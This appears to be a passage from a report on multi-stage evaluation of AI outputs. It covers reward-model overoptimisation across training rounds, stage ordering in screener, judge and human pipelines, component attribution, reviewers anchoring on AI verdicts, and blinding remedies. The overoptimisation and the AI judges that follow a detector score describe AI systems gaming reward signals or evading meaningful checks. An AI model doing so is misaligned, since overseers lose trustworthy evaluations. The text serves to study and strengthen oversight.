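The formulas for ideal training help explain why it works to restart from the original model, meaning the model before any training on comparisons. If every round continues from the previous model and stays near it, the rewards accumulate, and after *k* rounds the model is proportional to π₀ exp((*r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ)/β). A mistake in the first reward model remains in the sum even if all later ones have corrected it. If every round restarts from the original model and stays near it, only the latest reward counts. That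 would be a serious fault if each round taught a different goal, as in the chatbot example, but here it is an advantage because a reward model trained on all the comparisons already reflects those from earlier rounds.

In the experiments, models that continued from the previous round struggled to recover once they had overoptimised. After they overoptimised a second time, their average score from the simulated judge did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Moving only part of the way towards the latest model led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting, however, discards useful training and limits how far the model can move in one round.

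When the reward models were small, averaging old ones did not work as well as keeping the old comparisons. By the fourth round, averaging the larger reward models' scores or using the lowest score came close to the result from pooling all the data. With pooling, each new reward model takes more compute to train because the dataset keeps growing, whereas combining scores requires running several reward models while the language model trains.

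Most methods gained little after the third round, and every arrangement still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth. The simulated judge applied one fixed standard, which makes the problem easier than it would be with human evaluators who disagree or change their minds.

Even the most robust arrangement is somewhat path-dependent, because earlier language models wrote the answers that the evaluators compared. If the first round had gone differently, the later reward models would have been trained on different data.

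## Evaluation pipelines with several stages and how to test them

Before releasing a set of chatbot answers, a developer might use a cheap AI screener to remove the obvious failures, a stronger AI judge or panel to score the rest, and a human reviewer to make the final decision. Each stage affects the next by removing answers and often by passing on a score or a written verdict. Because answers are removed along the way, the order of the stages can affect the outcome even when every judgment stays fixed. Passing on a verdict can also change the next evaluator's judgment.

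### Which stages can be swapped

If two stages each apply a fixed pass mark and neither receives the other's verdict, their order doesn't affect which answers get through, because an answer must pass both.

The order still affects the cost. Suppose the AI screener costs one cent per answer and rejects half of them, while a human reviewer costs a dollar per answer and rejects a fifth. If the screener goes first, it costs $10 to screen 1,000 answers and $500 to review the 500 that pass. If the reviewer goes first, it costs $1,000 to review all the answers and $8 to screen the 800 that pass. In general, the cheaper order starts with the stage that has the lower cost per rejection, *c*/(1 − *p*), where *c* is the stage's cost per answer and *p* is the share of all answers it would pass.

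The order also changes the log. If both stages would reject an answer, the log includes only the earlier one's rejection. A developer who counts rejections to decide which stages to keep will therefore overrate the early ones.

Stages that keep the best *k* answers behave differently. Suppose two scorers rate four answers.

| Answer | Scorer A | Scorer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 4 | 1 | 5 |
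| x | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| y | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| z | 1 | 3 | 4 |

If the pipeline keeps two answers by A's scores and then one by B's, w and x go forward and x wins. In the opposite order, y and z go forward and y wins. Each step meets Plott's condition on its own, because the top scorers are the same however the developer batches the answers. The order matters when two different scorers are chained because each can remove an answer before the other has rated it. Keeping three answers in the first stage instead of two reverses the results, so starting with A selects y and starting with B selects x.

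A developer can avoid this by having both scorers rate every answer and picking the one with the highest total, which is y in any order. This gives up the savings from screening and requires the two scales to be comparable.

Order also matters when a pipeline combines a fixed pass mark with a best-*k* stage. For example, A might require at least 3 points while B keeps only its top-ranked option. If A goes first, w and x remain, and B keeps x. If B goes first, only y remains, and it fails A's test, so the pipeline returns nothing.

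Even with two fixed pass marks, the guarantee no longer holds if the second evaluator scores answers in batches. The experiments on batching showed that a judge's verdict on an item can depend on the other items in the prompt, and the earlier stage determines which items those are.

Some pipelines use one stage to decide who judges an item. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI model check 1,918 sentences for factual errors and sent the 280 on which it was least confident to people. On those sentences, the majority human judgment was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI's 60.5 percent. Overall accuracy rose from 87.7 percent for the AI alone to 89.3 percent, although the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences, which slightly inflates the result. A developer can't expect the same verdicts if the order is reversed. If people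 went first and passed on only the cases they were unsure about, a confident but mistaken person would decide sentences that the AI now decides.

The gain also depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts when it is likely to be wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried similar routing on questions from eight datasets and raised accuracy only from 68.9 to 69.3 percent. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of items, and the AI's stated confidence was a poor guide to which items those were.

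### Picking an answer or merging several

A stage can also write a new answer from the candidates it receives. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared this with picking one of the candidates. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 42 tasks, which ranged from debugging code to summarising reports. In one version of the pipeline, a panel of three other models compared the answers to each task in pairs and picked a winner. In another, Claude Sonnet merged them into a new answer. The table shows how often the result beat a single answer from Claude Opus, with ties counted as half a win.

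| Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Panel picks one answer | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| The three writers vote for one answer | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet merges the answers | 17.9% | 31.2% |

The original judges had also sat on the panel that picked the winners, so the first figure partly measures their agreement with themselves. When two models that had no part in the selection did the judging, the gap between picking and merging shrank from 63 points to 30, but remained large. The researchers attribute the gap to merging diluting the best answer with weaker material, while picking keeps it whole. They tested only one model as the merger and gave it only one attempt, so a better merging process might close more of the gap.

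When the panel chose among three answers from Claude Opus instead, the result was no better than a single answer. The independent judges called every comparison a tie. A selection stage therefore helps only if the candidates differ and the selector can tell which is better.

Merging also limits which stages a developer can reorder. The safety check has to come after the merge, because a screener that approves three answers has not approved the text made from them. For example, two of the answers might each leave out a different dangerous step, and the merged version could contain both steps. An analyst also can't replay old verdicts to find out what another merging order would have produced, because no one has judged the text that order would have created.

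### Which component made the decision

A log shows which stage flagged or rejected something, but not whether the outcome would have been the same without that stage. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, investigated this in an AI pipeline that looks for illegal Bitcoin transactions. The pipeline works as follows:

1. A detector gives each transaction a risk score, and another model scores the wallets linked to it.
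2. One AI agent gathers evidence and another retrieves relevant regulations.
3. An AI judge reads the evidence, the regulations and the risk score, and decides whether to flag the transaction.
4. A gate cancels the flag if the regulations that the judge cites don't support it.
5. A fixed rule flags the transaction anyway if any linked wallet scores at least 0.90.

The researchers saved the evidence for 120 transactions and reran the last three steps with different combinations of them switched off. A judge that is off abstains, a gate that is off lets every flag through, and a rule that is off never fires. They then calculated each component's Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

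$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here *C* is the set of *n* components, and *v*(*S*) is the chance of a flag when only the components in *S* are on. The formula averages the effect of switching on component *i* over every possible order of switching on the components.

Suppose the judge flags a transaction, and the gate and a second rule would each cancel the flag. Switching off only one of these two changes nothing, so a simple removal test would give neither any credit. The three components can also be added in six different orders, with each component's credit being its average effect across them. In the two orders where the judge comes first, it raises the chance of a flag from 0 to 1, and the next component lowers it back to 0. In the other four, nothing changes the outcome. The judge's credit is therefore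 1/3, and the gate and the rule each get −1/6. But in an actual run where the gate acts first, the rule has nothing left to cancel. Chaughule and colleagues found eight such cases when they tested a modified wallet rule, and they report both measures because average credit can differ from what happened in a particular run.

In the original pipeline, the wallet rule accounted for about 94 percent of the chance of a flag.

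| Transactions | Wallet rule | Judge | Gate | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 | 0.587 |
| 80 lawful ones chosen as controls | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 | 0.493 |
| 40 linked to wallets labelled illicit | +0.775 | 0 | 0 | 0.775 |

The judge received credit only on the controls, where every flag is a false alarm, and the gate cancelled most of those flags. The wallet rule's high share doesn't mean it works well, since only 8 of the 40 wallet-linked transactions were themselves illegal and the rule fired on 4 of those 8. In a separate test, the pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illegal transactions and 18 of 48 lawful ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

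The judge at first looked irrelevant because the software was cutting off long prompts without warning. When the researchers reproduced this fault with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the judge returned no verdict in 70 percent of cases. An auditor therefore has to check that each stage works before measuring its influence.

The researchers tested whether the judge relied on the evidence or on the detector's score by showing it identical evidence with a score of 0.10 and then 0.90. The pipeline's judge, Llama 3.1 8B, almost always flagged the case at the higher score and cleared it at the lower one. On real Bitcoin transactions, three other models did the same in every case when given the pipeline's instructions. Following the score is understandable there, because the data consist of anonymous numbers and the detector is fairly accurate. But on written cases where clear facts contradicted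 the score, Llama 3.1 8B followed the score in 96 percent of calls, compared with 16 percent for the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

Changing the score that the judge saw altered the chance of a final flag by only 3.7 percentage points, because the gate cancelled nearly all of the judge's flags and the wallet rule decided most of the other cases. Testing only the final decisions would not have revealed the judge's dependence on the score, which could matter if someone later removed the gate.

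Chaughule and colleagues then hid the scores from the judge. They sent a person every disagreement between the judge and the wallet rule, and every flag that the gate rejected. They tried this with two judges.

| Version and judge | Judge flags lawful, high-score cases | Judge flags lawful, low-score cases | Judge flags illegal cases | Lawful cases a person sees | Illegal cases a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
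| Scores visible, Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 35% |
| Scores visible, Qwen2.5 14B | 57% | 0% | 0% | 57% | 45% |
| Scores hidden, Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scores hidden, Qwen2.5 14B | 72% | 37% | 75% | 73% | 100% |

Without the detector's scores, Llama flagged everything, so its apparent ability to tell cases apart had come from the detector. Qwen did better, but 73 percent of the lawful transactions still reached a person, along with all 8 illegal ones. A bank whose transactions are nearly all lawful could not sustain that rate of review.

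The judge was also not fully blind. The agent that gathered the evidence had seen the scores, and it investigated high-score transactions differently. A statistical model could still use details such as the number of wallet lookups and tool errors to predict fairly well whether a transaction had a high score. To blind the judge properly, a developer would have to hide the score before the investigation starts.

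### Human reviewers before and after the AI's verdict

People at the end of a pipeline usually see what the AI concluded. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of when they see it, using 19 veterinary radiologists who checked each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's verdicts from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the verdicts and could then change their answers.

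| Measure | AI's verdict at once | AI's verdict after a provisional diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it flagged a finding | 71% | 65% |
| Overall accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clear-cut findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Agreement among radiologists (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.55 | 0.49 |

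Judging first made the radiologists somewhat more independent and took no more time, about 190 seconds per image in both groups. But they changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, about 5 percent of those that conflicted with the AI. They therefore gained little from the AI, although its 94 percent accuracy was higher than theirs. The higher agreement in the other group is not evidence of better judgment, since people who follow the same AI will agree more whether it is right or wrong.

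The difference between 71 and 65 percent is uncertain with so few participants. Comparing findings just above and just below the AI's threshold gives stronger evidence. The display marked a finding with a red triangle if the AI's confidence was at least 60 percent. Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start were 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above this threshold than just below it. For those who had first made their own judgment, the difference was 11 points. The AI's confidence is nearly the same on both sides of the threshold, so the triangle itself probably caused the difference.

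People don't always hold on to their first answer so firmly. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, a 2026 study, pathologists who had recorded their own assessments moved them about halfway towards the AI's on average. The AI's influence grew under time pressure.

A randomised trial of medical diagnosis found no clear overall difference between showing doctors an AI's analysis before they answered and showing it afterwards. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, those who saw it after answering scored 82 percent, and doctors' answers without AI scored 75 percent. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95 percent interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). On the final diagnosis and next steps,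 however, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

The order also influenced the AI in this trial. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The AI was told to analyse the case independently, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. A second opinion is independent only if the software gives the AI the case without the doctor's answer.

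Other studies compare reviewers who see the AI's verdict with reviewers who never do. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) studied a company's pipeline for AI-generated video ads, where AI judges flag possible errors and people accept or reject each one. On the same 60 ads, reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58 percent of scenes when they saw the AI's findings and 26 percent when they didn't. One person reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57 percent of scenes with the findings and 19 percent without them.

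The extra marks could be real errors that people overlook or false alarms that they accept too easily. There is evidence for both. Without the AI's findings, one reviewer's marking rate fell from 25 percent in the first third of the ads to 12 percent in the last third, which suggests fading attention. On a separate set of scenes with independent labels, the AI judge caught 26 of 29 faulty scenes, but only 26 of the 56 scenes it flagged were faulty. Reviewers in the main study accepted 75 percent of its findings, although the ads in that study probably contained more errors. The main study had no independent labels to show how many of the accepted findings were right.

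Wrong suggestions from an AI can make human readers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent for very experienced ones. Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 percent of scans as normal with or without false alarms from the AI, while false alarms cut inexperienced readers' rate from 63.3 to 23.3 percent.

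Whether people judge before or after seeing the AI's verdict matters most when their verdicts will later serve as an answer key. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label quotations from community meetings by theme. Without suggestions, the majority of a five-person panel agreed with 40 percent of GPT-4's labels. When annotators saw those labels as suggestions, agreement rose to between 81 and 87 percent, and the suggestions saved no time. The same model scored 0.47 against labels made without suggestions and 0.79 against labels its own suggestions had influenced. A developer who wants to measure an AI judge against people therefore has to collect their verdicts before showing them the judge's.

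Reviewers can also get help without seeing a verdict. In the fact-checking experiment, Jain and colleagues found that showing people the AI's label, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. Showing only the search results and quotations raised the combined accuracy from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. The benefit disappeared as the raters gained practice, so a developer would need to check periodically whether the help still works. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes letting experts decide what information a good answer must contain and using the AI only to look for it.

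### Replaying votes and rerunning judges

Replaying stored votes in other orders shows whether the rules are at fault, but pipeline logs often lack the data for this test. If scorer A screens answers w, x, y and z and rejects y and z, scorer B never sees those two, so the log cannot show that y would have won if B had gone first. A developer can collect the missing data by sending a random sample of answers through every stage, including those an early stage rejects. With 1,000 answers and a screener that rejects half, a 5 percent sample adds only about 25 reviews. The developer can also use the sample to estimate how many good answers the screener discards.

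When a developer reruns the judges instead, the answers must stay the same. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) compares verdicts on word-for-word identical texts, so any change must come from the judge. The test needs at least three runs: two in the original order to measure noise, and one in a different order.

Suppose a judge marks 200 answers pass or fail, and the developer then repeats the run twice, once in the same order and once in reverse. Compared with the first run, 10 verdicts (5 percent) change in the same order and 18 (9 percent) change in reverse. The reversed run therefore has 4 percentage points more changes than plain repetition.

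That excess could be due to chance. Suppose 4 answers changed both times, leaving 14 that changed only on reversal and 6 that changed only on repetition. If order had no effect, each of these 20 answers would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for the excess runs from about −0.3 to 8.3 points, a range that includes both no order effect and a substantial one. If the true rates matched those in the sample, the developer would need about 490 answers for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

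Repeating a run with nothing changed can overturn a test's conclusion. Chaughule and colleagues also tested RiskTagger, a published system in which a language model grades how suspicious a cryptocurrency address is. Adding false high-risk tags changed the grades of 21 of 40 addresses, but rerunning the system with no changes also altered 21 of the 40 grades.

Fixing the random seed can reduce this noise, but results may still differ on another machine. When the researchers ran the same Llama model with the same inputs on two computers, its decisions on whether to flag a case matched in only 97.5 percent of 479 pairs. Both runs in a comparison should therefore use the same hardware and software. It also helps to test a change that should have no effect. The researchers altered the risk score in the version that hid it from the judge and confirmed that all 600 replies stayed identical. If the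 replies had changed, the score would have been leaking into the prompt.

How much of the pipeline to rerun depends on what the test is meant to measure. Rerunning only the judge on saved evidence isolates the judge's effect, but that evidence still reflects any influence an earlier stage had on what the investigator looked for. Measuring the full effect of hiding a score requires rerunning the investigation too.

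Human reviewers are harder to test because they remember earlier cases. A developer can randomly assign different people to each order. Another option is to have each person judge half of the cases with the AI's verdict visible and half without it, and to switch the halves for other reviewers. Both designs need more than a few reviewers because some people are stricter than others.

### Choosing a remedy

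The remedies differ in cost and in the source of path dependence that they address.

| Remedy | Source it addresses | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding | Judges | Lost information, and sometimes more cases for people to review | Clues in the evidence |
| Random order, averaged over several runs | Judges and rules | A new set of judgments for each order, but almost nothing for stored votes | Effects that occur in every order |
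| Fixed, published order | None, though it stops people from choosing an order to suit themselves | Almost nothing | The full effect of that order |
| Joint refitting | Rules, or the model in training if the developer retrains it on all the feedback together | Little for stored votes, but a full training run for a model | Influences already in the votes |
| Reporting disagreement | None, though it makes effects from any source visible | Extra test runs and time to settle disputed cases | The decision itself |

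Blinding keeps earlier judgments from reaching an evaluator, but hiding one field is often not enough. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, some radiologists saw the AI's verdict in their list of cases before choosing whether to open a scan in the AI-supported software. The anchoring experiments by Kapetanovic and colleagues showed that telling an evaluator to ignore a score is less reliable than withholding it.

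Separate judgments also take more computation. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes an AI that assessed many comments on a scientific paper in one conversation. The AI didn't have to reread the paper for each comment, but its early judgments influenced its later ones. The study suggests assessing each comment separately or resetting the conversation between them.

A single random order still leaves the result to chance, as a randomly drawn bracket does. The developer therefore has to average over several orders or use a balanced design such as a Williams square. Each extra order means paying human reviewers for another full review. In the video-ad study, one review cost about a dollar without the AI's findings and $1.40 with them.

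Publishing a fixed order takes little effort and makes the evaluation repeatable. This can be enough when there is a good reason for the order, such as running a test that needs few resources before one that needs many. But the result depends on the order just as much as before, and evaluators who know the order may still gain by misreporting their views.

Joint refitting is the most worthwhile fix when a replay shows that the rule is at fault. In a pipeline, the equivalent is to combine the scores from every stage at the end instead of letting each stage remove answers. To reduce the number of answers that every stage must score, a developer can keep an early screen for obvious failures, with a fixed and lenient pass mark, and apply the combined score to every answer that passes.

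If a model has already trained on the pipeline's approvals, correcting the votes does not repair it, and the developer would have to retrain it from an earlier version.

When a human reviewer is the last stage of the pipeline, a developer can combine blinding with disclosure by using the radiology study's two steps and logging both of the reviewer's answers. If the reviewer and the AI still disagree, the pipeline needs a default set in advance, such as withholding the answer until a second person has reviewed it.
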